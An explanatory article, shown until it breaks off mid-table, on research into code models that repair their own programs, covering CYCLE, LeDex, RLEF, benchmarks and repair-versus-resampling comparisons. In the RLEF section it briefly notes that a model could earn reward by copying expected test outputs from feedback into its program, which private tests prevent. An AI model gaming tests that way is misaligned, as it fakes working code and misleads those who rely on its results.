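# Baishakhi Ray on self-refinement and the reliability of generated code

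## What does it mean for a model to repair its own code, and what has Ray worked on?

Baishakhi Ray is an associate professor of computer science at Columbia University who works across AI, software engineering and security. Her group, ARiSE Lab, wants to make code "not just easier to write, but easier to trust". She has also long had a tie to Amazon, and one of the two main studies below lists her under AWS AI Labs, a research group in the company's cloud business.

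Much of Ray's recent work concerns code models, which are language models trained to write programs. These models often get a program wrong at the first attempt. In self-refinement, a model revises its own program, usually after a test run has exposed a fault (some papers call this self-repair or self-debugging). In *CYCLE*, Ding, Min and colleagues (2024) trained small code models to revise their programs using test results. In *LeDex* (NeurIPS 2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues added written explanations of the fault and a stage of reinforcement learning. Ray co-authored both papers. Yangruibo Ding, who led CYCLE, was a doctoral student in her lab, and Nan Jiang of Purdue University did the LeDex work as an intern at AWS.

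From 2025 Ray turned from short programming exercises to repair agents, in which a language model searches a real code base, edits files and runs tests on its own. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, studied how such agents repair code. Later that year Ray and four co-authors presented REFINE, a module that takes a partly correct patch from a repair tool and tries to complete it. Columbia Technology Ventures now offers it for licensing under the title *AI patch refinement for higher-accuracy LLM-based code repair*.

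Apart from the experiments, Ray argued in a March 2025 keynote, *AI for Code Generation to Software Engineering*, that coding tools often miss security, efficiency and maintainability. Two opinion papers Ray co-wrote, *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) and *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026), discuss what would give a developer good reason to rely on code from an AI agent.

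CYCLE begins its case for self-refinement with the difficulties developers have with generated code. Ding and colleagues cite earlier user research by Barke and others, which found that developers without a clear plan trust generated code less and keep running it to check it. When the code fails, they struggle to debug it because they did not write it. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gives a faulty answer to a short exercise. The program is only 14 lines long, but its nested loops make the error hard to find by eye. When the researchers gave the program back to GPT-3.5 with the test results, it returned the same faulty code, which leaves the repair to a developer who did not write it.

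### The repair loop

The loop begins with a problem description in ordinary language, often with one or two examples of the correct output. The model writes a first program using only this information. This single attempt is called one-time generation, and for years most evaluations measured only this.

Separate software then runs the program on a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs. If every test passes, the loop ends. Otherwise, the software collects the execution feedback, which may be an error message or a failed test with its expected and actual output. It puts the problem description, the faulty program and the feedback into a new prompt. The model then writes a revised program, which goes through the same tests.

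Ding and colleagues stop the loop when the program passes, when the model has made four revisions, or when a revision leaves the program unchanged. They treat an unchanged program as a sign that the model can get no further with the feedback it has. The model learns nothing lasting from this process, because its weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes between rounds.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a counting problem. In how many ways can 2 × 1 dominoes fill a board 3 squares high and *n* squares long? The model's program returns 1 for *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, returns 3 for *n* = 2, and for anything longer adds the two previous answers:

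f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2)

This produces 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, 47. The test for *n* = 2 passes because the program has that answer built in. The test for *n* = 8 fails because the program returns 47 instead of 153. The model then receives this mismatch and is asked either to fix the code or to explain the mistake first and then fix it.

The feedback shows that the answer is wrong but not why. The program's rule is correct for a board two squares high, where the last column holds either one upright domino or the ends of two flat ones, but it fails on a board three squares high. If *n* is odd, that board has an odd number of squares and cannot be tiled, so even the program's answer for *n* = 1 is wrong and should be 0.

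For even *n*, find the first vertical line, reading from the left, that no domino crosses. The block to its left may be two columns wide, and then there are 3 ways to fill it. Or it may be four, six or more columns wide, and for each of those widths there are exactly 2 ways that leave no earlier uncrossed line. So

f(n) = 3f(n − 2) + 2f(n − 4) + 2f(n − 6) + … + 2f(0)

Write out the same equation for f(n − 2), subtract it from this one, and nearly everything cancels:

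f(n) = 4f(n − 2) − f(n − 4)

Starting from f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 3, this gives 11, 41 and then 153, as the test requires. No small edit to the original line would have got there. The model has to give up the idea behind its first program, with only one wrong number to prompt it. (Both of the example inputs are even, incidentally. A revision that got the even boards right and still returned 1 for *n* = 1 would pass.)

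### Where the feedback comes from

The 153 came from a test supplied with the problem, written by somebody who knew the right answer. CYCLE and LeDex both rely on supplied tests of this kind, but a developer who wants a new function may well have none to give. CYCLE also uses the same test suite to provide feedback and to decide whether the repair succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against a related practice, in which an evaluator shows a model results from hidden tests that it would not have in real use.

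The model can write the tests instead, but then it must also supply the expected outputs. A model that used the two-row rule could give 47 as the expected output for *n* = 8, and the faulty program would pass. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that model-written tests are noisy and that their errors tend to match those in the code the model wrote alongside them. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) compared supplied tests with self-generated ones on basic programming problems. Supplied tests brought significant gains over successive rounds, but with self-generated tests some pass rates fell below those of the first attempt.

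*Nexus* (2025) shows how much repair can depend on the expected outputs. It gave GPT-4.1-Mini one round to repair buggy programs. When the expected outputs came from a method that uses several cooperating agents and checks their work by running code, 69.32% of the repaired programs passed a hidden test suite. The figure was 28.41% when a model had simply written down the expected outputs. A wrong expected output may even lead the model to change code that was correct.

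A model can also criticise its own program without using tests. *Self-Refine* (2023) described this version of the loop, in which one model alternates between writing feedback and revising its draft, and reported gains of up to 13 percentage points on code generation. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) used both approaches. Its method raised accuracy by up to 12% where unit tests were available. On database queries, which came without tests, having the model explain its own code raised it by 2–3%. The tasks differed, so the tests may not explain the whole difference in gains.

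Still, there is reason to expect a gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model's verdict on its own work, without an independent observation, as "another inference over substantially the same record". It also cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which unaided self-correction on reasoning tasks often failed and sometimes lowered performance, though it adds that the size of the effect may differ in newer models. Some researchers now train models to self-correct unaided. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to review and correct its code without outside feedback at the time of use.

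### How researchers score a repair

The usual score for code models is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts passes the test suite. Generating exactly *k* programs per problem and counting successes gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore generate a larger number *n* (they used 200), count the *c* programs that pass, and work out the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

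pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* selected programs fail. Suppose a model writes four programs and one is correct. Of the six possible pairs, three include the correct program, so pass@2 is 0.5. Treating each attempt as an independent one-in-four chance gives 0.44, which is too low.

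Extra attempts help a lot even without feedback. Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Drawing several fresh programs from the same prompt and keeping any that passes is called resampling, and it is the obvious alternative to self-refinement. A self-refinement loop with four revisions produces up to five programs, so it is fairer to compare it with pass@5 than with pass@1.

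The repair rate is the share of initially wrong programs that pass the test suite after refinement. If 40% of a model's programs pass at first and its repair rate is 10%, refinement fixes a tenth of the remaining 60%, and the overall pass rate rises to 46%.

Three collections of problems recur in this work.

| Benchmark | Problems | Tests per problem | Problems used in CYCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 on average | 164 |
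| MBPP | 974 | 3 | 426 |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.2 on average in the test half | 1,280 |

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model had trained on much of GitHub's public code and might have seen the answers to existing exercises. Each problem asks for a single Python function. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote each problem, typically in one sentence, along with a solution and three tests. CYCLE uses a cleaned-up subset without the ambiguous problems.

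APPS is much harder. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) gathered its problems from coding websites such as Codeforces, at levels from introductory to collegiate competition, and split them evenly between training and testing. CYCLE's training problems came from some of the same websites, so Ding and colleagues used only the 5,000 test problems and dropped any whose description closely resembled one in their training set, which left 1,280.

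### What models could do without special training

Small open models often repeat their faulty code when asked to repair it. Ding and colleagues gave two of them, CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters and StarCoder with 3 billion, their own faulty HumanEval programs along with the test results. CodeGen returned an exact copy of the faulty program in 42.2% of cases and StarCoder in 64.8%. Jiang and colleagues also remark that simple repeats were very common when they prompted untrained models.

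Copying is only loosely related to repair. StarCoder copied more often than CodeGen, yet refinement raised its HumanEval pass rate from 23.8% to 26.8%, while CodeGen's rose from 21.9% to 23.8%. On 164 problems, those are gains of about five problems and three, so the difference between the models is small. On the harder APPS problems, CodeGen's pass rate stayed at 7.1% after up to four revisions.

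Removing the test feedback gives a better sign that these models were not using it. The smallest CodeGen model, with 350 million parameters, scored 24.1% on MBPP when it saw only the problem and its faulty program, and 21.8% when the test results were added. It also did better without them on HumanEval, but only by about one problem, and there was no difference on APPS. The prompt format might explain this, since nobody had trained these models on prompts containing test results. The researchers did allow for this by switching to a plainer format that worked, after CYCLE's own template made the untrained models write comments instead of code.

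LeDex reports that three larger models failed to repair most of their wrong solutions on MBPP. When prompted for an explanation before the fix, StarCoder with 15 billion parameters repaired 4.43% of its wrong solutions and GPT-3.5-Turbo repaired 28.90%. When prompted for the fix alone, they repaired 2.58% and 26.24%. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, repaired about 10% with either prompt.

All of these models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures don't show what current systems can do. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested a similar loop on four models from 2024 and 2025. Three of them solved at least as many HumanEval problems in up to five sequential attempts with error feedback as in five independent samples, while generating less text. The exception was the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

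Small models still seem to have difficulty using feedback to repair their own code. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested code models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found no detectable difference between the effects of real execution feedback and an uninformative placebo. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, models that saw their own failed program along with the placebo did 6 to 7 percentage points worse than models that started over.

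## How does CYCLE teach a model to repair its code, and how much does it gain?

CYCLE continues training an existing code model on examples that each contain a problem, a wrong program, the test results for that program and a correct program. Ordinary training data has few such examples, because programmers mostly publish finished code without their failed drafts and test output. Ding and colleagues therefore produced their own examples from the mistakes of the models they wanted to train. They did this for four small models, two sizes of CodeGen (350 million and 2.7 billion parameters) and two of StarCoder (1 billion and 3 billion).

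### Collecting the model's mistakes

The problems come from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition exercises with tests and canonical solutions, which are known to be correct. Ding and colleagues dropped problems that had very long descriptions or no Python solution, which left 7,108 of 13,328.

In the first phase, the researchers fine-tuned each model, training it further on a smaller, targeted set of canonical solutions. They used up to 50 solutions per problem, or 233,703 examples in all. Public code varies widely in quality, and a model trained on it may fail in random ways that produce uninformative test results. The researchers expected fine-tuning to bring the model's wrong programs closer to correct ones.

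They then had the fine-tuned model write 10 programs for each problem and ran the tests on all 71,080. If a program failed, they stored it with its test results and paired it with a canonical solution. If it passed, they made it the target in place of the canonical solution, to reinforce what the model could already do. CodeContests also includes wrong programs by human contestants, but the researchers wanted the model to learn from its own errors, since those are the ones it will have to repair.

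This method requires existing tests and canonical solutions, and Ding and colleagues list both requirements as limitations. Competition exercises have both, but may not reflect the complexity of real software. Mature projects often have tests too, but matching each function to its tests automatically is hard. The researchers also trained and tested CYCLE only on Python.

### Training on the mistakes

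In the second phase, the model learns to write the correct program from the same kind of prompt that the repair loop uses, which contains the problem description, the faulty program and the execution feedback. Short labels separate these parts, and the whole prompt is written as code comments so that it still resembles ordinary code.

The training objective is next-token prediction, as in the model's original training. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) Call the description D, the faulty program F, the feedback E and the tokens of the correct program c₁, c₂ and so on. The loss for one example is

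L = − Σₙ log P(cₙ | D, F, E, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

At each position in the correct program, the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training to reduce the loss makes the correct tokens more likely. The first phase uses the same formula without F and E.

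This training doesn't run any tests. The model learns by imitating a known answer, so a different program that would pass every test still counts as a bad prediction. If the faulty program rests on the wrong idea, as in the domino example, the target may be closer to a rewrite than a repair.

Under this formula, a model can also get a fairly low loss by copying the faulty program, which often shares many tokens with the correct one. Models already copied a lot before this training. To discourage copying, Ding and colleagues hide a random 5% of the faulty program's tokens during training, a technique they call the Past Generation Mask. The tokens stay in the prompt, but the model's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier text, cannot use them. The researchers also tried masking 0%, 15% and 30%. The higher ratios did worse, especially on MBPP, perhaps because they hid parts of the program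 worth keeping.

Refinement examples make up 25% of the training data in this phase. The rest are canonical solutions with only the problem description as a prompt. Without these solutions, the model might come to depend on seeing a faulty program and get worse at first attempts. Of the five shares the researchers tried, 25% gave the best overall balance, although a model trained only on refinement examples did slightly better on APPS (9.1% against 8.7%). They trained one model per setting and compared the settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so small differences don't mean much.

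The third phase is the repair loop, which allows up to four revisions. Ding and colleagues chose that limit to balance performance and running time. The pass rate of CYCLE-350M, the smallest version, was still rising at the fourth revision, while those of the comparison models usually levelled off after one or two.

### How large the gains are

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 63.5%. This is the relative gain for CYCLE-350M on MBPP-Sanitized, the cleaned-up version of MBPP, where refinement raised the pass rate from 19.9% to 32.6%. The absolute gain is 12.7 percentage points, or 54 of the 426 problems. The relative gain looks larger because the initial pass rate was low.

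The table gives all the results for CYCLE. The last column gives the repair rate, worked out from the two pass rates.

| Model | Benchmark | First attempt | After refinement | Gain in points | Relative gain | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYCLE-350M | HumanEval | 14.0% | 20.7% | 6.7 | 47.9% | 8% |
| CYCLE-350M | MBPP-Sanitized | 19.9% | 32.6% | 12.7 | 63.5% | 16% |
| CYCLE-350M | APPS | 7.5% | 8.7% | 1.2 | 15.6% | 1% |
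| CYCLE-1B | HumanEval | 18.3% | 22.0% | 3.7 | 20.0% | 5% |
| CYCLE-1B | MBPP-Sanitized | 25.8% | 35.8% | 10.0 | 39.1% | 13% |
| CYCLE-1B | APPS | 8.9% | 10.9% | 2.0 | 22.8% | 2% |
| CYCLE-2.7B | HumanEval | 21.4% | 29.3% | 7.9 | 37.1% | 10% |
| CYCLE-2.7B | MBPP-Sanitized | 35.8% | 48.5% | 12.7 | 35.3% | 20% |
| CYCLE-2.7B | APPS | 9.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 | 27.6% | 3% |
| CYCLE-3B | HumanEval | 24.4% | 29.9% | 5.5 | 22.5% | 7% |
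| CYCLE-3B | MBPP-Sanitized | 36.3% | 51.3% | 15.0 | 41.3% | 24% |
| CYCLE-3B | APPS | 9.0% | 11.3% | 2.3 | 25.3% | 3% |

On MBPP-Sanitized, CYCLE-3B gained more points than the smallest model and repaired a larger share of its wrong programs, though its relative gain was lower. About three-quarters of its wrong programs still stayed wrong. On APPS, no version repaired more than about 3% of its wrong programs. Ding and colleagues write that CYCLE-2.7B refines "27.6% more samples" on APPS that it first got wrong, but 27.6% is the relative rise in its pass rate.

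Some of the improvement might come from extra practice on competition problems. To check this, the researchers trained a control version of each model on the same problems for the same number of passes, using only correct programs. The 3-billion-parameter control gained 5.0 points from refinement on MBPP-Sanitized and nothing on HumanEval, compared with 15.0 and 5.5 for CYCLE-3B. Practice on correct code explains only a small part of the gain on those two benchmarks. On APPS, the control gained 1.2 points and CYCLE-3B gained 2.3, so the advantage is less clear. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also found that small models struggle to revise their own code without training for it.

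The refinement training did little or no harm to first attempts. Only CYCLE-2.7B on HumanEval scored lower than the original model, by about one problem.

Ding and colleagues also claim that CYCLE lets a model match or beat others about three times its size. CYCLE-350M beats the original StarCoder-1B on all three benchmarks when both refine their programs. It beats the control version of StarCoder-1B on two, but scores lower on APPS, with 8.7% against 9.3%.

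The claim that CYCLE-1B matches StarCoder-3B is weaker. After refinement, CYCLE-1B scores 22.0% on HumanEval and 35.8% on MBPP-Sanitized, close to the larger model's first attempts (23.8% and 35.1%). But when StarCoder-3B also refines its programs, it reaches 26.8% and 40.5%, nearly five points ahead on each. APPS is the only benchmark where CYCLE-1B leads whether or not StarCoder-3B refines.

More recent models repair a far larger share of their errors without this training. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30% of its failures on HumanEval and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73%, compared with 5% to 10% for the CYCLE models. Llama and Gemini are much larger or much newer than the CYCLE models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method.

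### Does the model use the test results?

Ding and colleagues tested this by removing the test results from the prompt, so that CYCLE-350M saw only the problem and its faulty program. Its pass rate after refinement fell from 20.7% to 15.9% on HumanEval, from 32.6% to 29.5% on MBPP-Sanitized and from 8.7% to 8.5% on APPS. (The paper prints the HumanEval difference as 20.2%, but a rise from 15.9 to 20.7 is about 30%.)

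The control model got no such benefit from the results. It scored 14.0% on HumanEval with or without them, and it did better without them on MBPP-Sanitized (26.0% against 23.0%) and APPS (8.3% against 7.7%). This is good evidence that refinement training taught CYCLE to use feedback, at least on the two easier benchmarks. The control's usual scores also understate what it can do. When the control is scored without the results on MBPP-Sanitized and APPS, CYCLE's lead shrinks from 9.6 points to 6.6 on the first and from 1.0 to 0.4 on the second.

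How much of CYCLE's gain depends on feedback varies a lot between benchmarks. On MBPP-Sanitized, CYCLE-350M rose from 19.9% to 29.5% without seeing any test results, which is about three-quarters of its full gain. On HumanEval, it got less than a third of its full gain that way. Some of the improvement without feedback probably comes from having four more tries. CYCLE's refinement training always included test results, so removing them also gives the model an unfamiliar prompt, and the drop may overstate how much the test results help.

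The mask had a small effect. With it, CYCLE-350M solved one more problem on HumanEval, five more on MBPP-Sanitized and about eleven more on APPS. The share of revisions that were exact copies fell from 8.2% to 7.1% on HumanEval and from 15.7% to 12.9% on MBPP-Sanitized. Copying was already fairly uncommon without the mask, which suggests that the refinement examples were the main reason the model avoided it.

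### Is refinement better than starting again?

The gains so far come from comparing up to five programs with one, which favours refinement. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. An untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 12.2 points over a single attempt when it could repair its failures using test feedback, but 18.3 points when it resampled the same number of times without feedback.

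Ding and colleagues made this comparison for CYCLE-350M. They allowed the model five programs per problem, either a first attempt and four revisions or five attempts from the same prompt. The table compares refinement with the best resampling result.

| Benchmark | Refinement | Resampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 18.9% | 3 more problems with refinement |
| MBPP-Sanitized | 32.3% | 32.1% | 1 more problem with refinement |
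| APPS | 8.7% | 9.1% | about 5 more problems with resampling |

(The main results give 32.6% for refinement on MBPP-Sanitized, a difference of about one problem.)

The gaps are so small that neither method is clearly better, and the researchers see no significant difference in performance. The resampling figures all use the same temperature for every benchmark, 0.6, which controls how varied the model's attempts are. At 0.2, the attempts were more alike and resampling reached only 15.2% on HumanEval. Beam search, which looks for the most probable programs, reached 13.4%. Refinement would have looked much stronger against either of those results.

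In CYCLE's evaluation on MBPP-Sanitized, refinement took 763 seconds of model time, compared with 1,148 for resampling at a temperature of 0.6. Resampling generated five programs at once, which used more memory on the two graphics cards and so limited how many problems they could handle at a time. Different hardware might narrow the gap.

Both columns in the table use the model after CYCLE's training, so they show how best to use that model but not whether the training was worthwhile. To test that, the researchers could have compared five fresh attempts by the control model with CYCLE's five programs, but they don't report this comparison.

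They reply that resampling explores several approaches while refinement improves one, and that the two work well together. On MBPP-Sanitized, a single attempt at a temperature of 0.8 passed roughly 260 of the 1,323 individual tests, but five attempts passed 513 between them, so different attempts must have passed different tests.

When the researchers refined each of five initial programs at a temperature of 0.6, the pass rate rose from 18.9% to 28.1% on HumanEval, from 32.1% to 46.6% on MBPP-Sanitized and from 9.1% to 11.9% on APPS. The paper labels these scores pass@5, but five programs with up to four revisions each can mean 25 programs per problem. The fair comparison would be 25 fresh attempts, which the paper doesn't report. Combining sampling with refinement may well be better, but this experiment can't separate its benefit from that of up to 20 extra tries.

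Later work on small untrained models also found that feedback could make repair as good as resampling but no better. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems where all eight earlier attempts had failed. This gave 290 model-problem pairs, and each method got four more attempts at each pair. Fresh attempts solved 26 pairs. Showing the model its failed code solved 8, and adding facts from the test run raised this to 26. The feedback seems to have offset the harm of showing the failed code, but İşcan warns that a tie in this sample does not prove the two methods equivalent.

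### The same comparison in larger models

Ding and colleagues trained no model above 3 billion parameters and say that their findings may not carry over to much larger ones. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had already compared repair with resampling on HumanEval and 300 APPS problems, using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any special training. The model writes several initial programs, then explains what is wrong with each failure and writes one or more repairs. Olausson, Inala and colleagues count both the initial programs and the repairs, and compare the result with the same total number of fresh attempts.

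The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. Repair beat resampling by up to a relative 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and by up to 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval, where it was already close to the maximum, and almost nothing on APPS. One reason is that the problems a model can repair well tend to be the ones it could also solve by trying again.

The balance between new programs and repairs also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote ten initial programs for an APPS problem and repaired each once, its pass rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two and repaired each ten times, the rate was 3% lower than with 22 fresh attempts. More starting points make it more likely that at least one is close to correct. CYCLE's standard loop has only one, so this result supports combining refinement with resampling, though the CYCLE experiment doesn't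 settle the question.

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on CodeContests with three attempts per problem. GPT-4o solved 25.3% of problems with independent attempts and 24.3% with feedback, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 26.2% and 27.4%. Feedback gave a clear advantage only after they trained the Llama models with reinforcement learning.

Repair may compare better with resampling as models improve, since it did at least as well for the three larger models in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*. But its biggest lead was only 3.6 points, and the two methods used different temperatures, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

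Olausson and colleagues suspected that models struggle to repair their code mainly because they explain their own errors poorly. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for Code Llama on HumanEval, the share of attempted repairs that passed rose from 9.1% to 39.3%. To test whether GPT-4 had the same weakness, they asked 16 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 of its failed programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed was 52.6% with the human explanations, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's own.

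The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. The participants sometimes wrote that they were unsure, but GPT-4 never did.

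## Do explanations and reinforcement learning make models better at repair?

If poor explanations hold repair back, training a model to explain its errors might help. Jiang and colleagues tried this with LeDex on the open models StarCoder-15B, CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B. They then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### How LeDex builds its training data

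The problems come from CodeContests and the training parts of MBPP and APPS. StarCoder and CodeLlama generated 20 programs per problem, and the researchers ran the tests, which left 40,780 different wrong programs. They gave each one to GPT-3.5-Turbo with the problem description and the execution feedback, and asked it to explain the fault and then fix it.

The researchers then tested the fixes and kept the 13,735 that passed every test. They kept 46 fixes per 100 wrong programs on MBPP, but only 26 on CodeContests. Tests can't check an explanation, so the researchers counted it as correct if the fix that followed it passed the tests. Some wrong explanations were probably counted as correct, since a model can misdescribe a fault and still fix it.

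The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these examples and on correct first attempts. They used two versions of the prompt, one asking only for a fix and the other for an explanation and then a fix. The faulty program appears in the prompt but doesn't count towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

### The two rewards

Fine-tuning uses only the successful fixes, but reinforcement learning can also use the failures. LeDex scores each fix *r* with

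R(r) = 5(S_cb + S_ut) − 5

S_ut is the share of tests that the fix passes. S_cb is the fix's average similarity, measured by CodeBLEU, to fixes of the same program that are known to pass. Both range from 0 to 1, so the reward ranges from −5 to 5.

The researchers included similarity because the share of tests passed takes only a few values, and they wanted a smoother signal. But a failing fix can then outscore one that works. A fix with a similarity of 0.9 that passes 80% of the tests scores 5 × 1.7 − 5 = 3.5, while a fix with a similarity of 0.4 that passes all of them scores 5 × 1.4 − 5 = 2. This happens whenever the failing fix's lead in similarity (here 0.5) is larger than the share of tests it fails (here 0.2). Correct but unusual solutions are the most likely to be outscored this way.

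The reward for an explanation *e* is

R(e) = (50·S_ex − 35) / 3

S_ex is the average similarity between the new explanation and those that preceded successful fixes. To compare them, a language model turns each explanation into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. A similarity of 0.7 scores 0, 1.0 scores 5 and 0.4 scores −5. The researchers chose this scale because most explanations in their data fell between 0.4 and 1.0. Because the score measures only resemblance, an explanation that confuses ascending with descending order might still score well.

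LeDex gives the two rewards separately, one at the end of the explanation and one at the end of the code. A good explanation can therefore be rewarded even if the fix that follows fails.

### How much repair improved

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with stricter tests. Each model wrote 100 programs per problem and got one attempt to repair each incorrect program. The table gives the repair rates, averaged over the four benchmarks.

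| Model | Prompt asks for | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-15B | Fix only | 6.90% | 16.27% | 17.50% |
| StarCoder-15B | Explanation and fix | 6.41% | 16.56% | 17.59% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Fix only | 8.65% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Explanation and fix | 8.10% | 17.60% | 20.84% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Fix only | 11.64% | 18.96% | 22.58% |
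| CodeLlama-13B | Explanation and fix | 11.97% | 20.06% | 23.50% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 1.0 to 3.6 points. The paper gives no error bars, so the smallest gains are uncertain. Even the best model failed to repair about three-quarters of its wrong programs.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the training data came from a weaker model. When CodeLlama-34B wrote the explanations and fixes instead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuning raised CodeLlama-13B's repair rate to only 15.60% when the prompt asked for a fix alone. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 22.74%, about the same as with GPT-3.5-Turbo's data.

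### Better repair or better first attempts?

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning improves pass@1 by up to 15.92%. This figure is in percentage points and compares pass rates after repair, so it also includes any improvement in first attempts.

Fine-tuning raised StarCoder-15B's first-attempt pass rate on MBPP from 37.70% to 47.41%. Its pass rate after repair, when it was prompted only for a fix, rose from 40.64% to 56.66%. Repair therefore added 2.9 points before training and 9.3 after. Of the 16-point rise in the final score, 9.7 points came from better first attempts and 6.3 from better repair. The 15.92-point rise for MBPP and HumanEval combined divides similarly, into about 8.5 points from first attempts and 7.4 from repair.

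The models still learned to repair. As a control, Jiang and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B only to write correct programs. This model's first attempts on MBPP were nearly as good as those of the version fine-tuned on all the data (46.18% against 48.87%), but repair raised its score by only 3.0 points, compared with 9.2 for the other version.

Another run fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on its own explanations and fixes, again discarding those that failed the tests. Its pass rate after repair on MBPP and HumanEval combined rose from 42.80% to 51.05%, compared with 57.21% when it was fine-tuned on GPT-3.5-Turbo's data.

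When the model was trained on its own data, most of the gain was again in first attempts, which improved by about 7 points. The repair rate, calculated from the pass rates, rose only from 9% to 12%, compared with 21% when GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model, supplied the data. Reinforcement learning on the model's own data added less than a point to the pass rate.

### What the explanations add

Asking a trained model to explain the fault before writing a fix changed its repair rate by between −0.5 and +1.1 points. The explanations may still have been useful as training data, since every trained model had learned from them, even when it wrote only a fix. Testing this would require a model trained on the fixes alone, and the researchers don't report one.

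Explanations might also help developers dealing with faulty programs. Developers rated explanations for 50 wrong programs on a scale of 1 to 5, with two people scoring each explanation. StarCoder-15B's explanations averaged 1.73 before training, 2.60 after fine-tuning and 2.76 after reinforcement learning, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged 3.21. GPT-4 also rated the explanations and ranked the models in the same order, with slightly higher scores.

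In one example, a program returned "Not matched!" where the test expected "Not Matched!", with a capital M. The fine-tuned model's explanation, that the program stopped before checking every search term, was wrong and scored 1. After reinforcement learning, the model's explanation pointed to the difference between the two messages and scored 4.

The training clearly improved the explanations, but they were still poor on average. The rating guide describes an explanation rated 3 as about half wrong, with only very vague hints. Jiang and colleagues write that the explanations help developers understand bugs better, but they collected only ratings and didn't measure whether anyone fixed a program faster or more often.

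### Reinforcement learning on test results alone

Gehring and colleagues used a simpler reward in RLEF, with no score for similarity or explanations. Their Llama 3.1 models got up to three attempts at each CodeContests problem and received the results of a few public tests after each failure. The reward was +1 if the final program passed every test, including a private set, and −1 if it failed any. The private tests prevent a model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its program.

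The table shows the share of test problems solved with three attempts, before and after this training.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

This is stronger evidence of better repair than LeDex provides, since Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of fresh attempts.

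The researchers also replaced the feedback with test results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired fewer errors, so they must have been using the feedback's content. But their chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries fell only slightly, so some of the benefit seems to come from trying more varied programs, regardless of the feedback.

The gains were smaller on easier problems and with more attempts. On a stricter version of HumanEval, the trained 70B model scored 80.4% with feedback and 78.6% without it. With 100 programs generated per CodeContests problem and ten submitted, training raised the 70B model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%.

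Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned both models on successful repair sessions from the 70B model, but neither improved on the test problems, even though fine-tuning had produced most of the gains in LeDex. The starting models may explain the difference. These Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuning did help versions that hadn't been.

### Newer models repair code without special training

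For *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, published in April 2026, Johin Arimbur gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem. The problems included 257 from MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, after repair | HumanEval repair rate | MBPP, first attempt | MBPP, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 29.6% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 60.7% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
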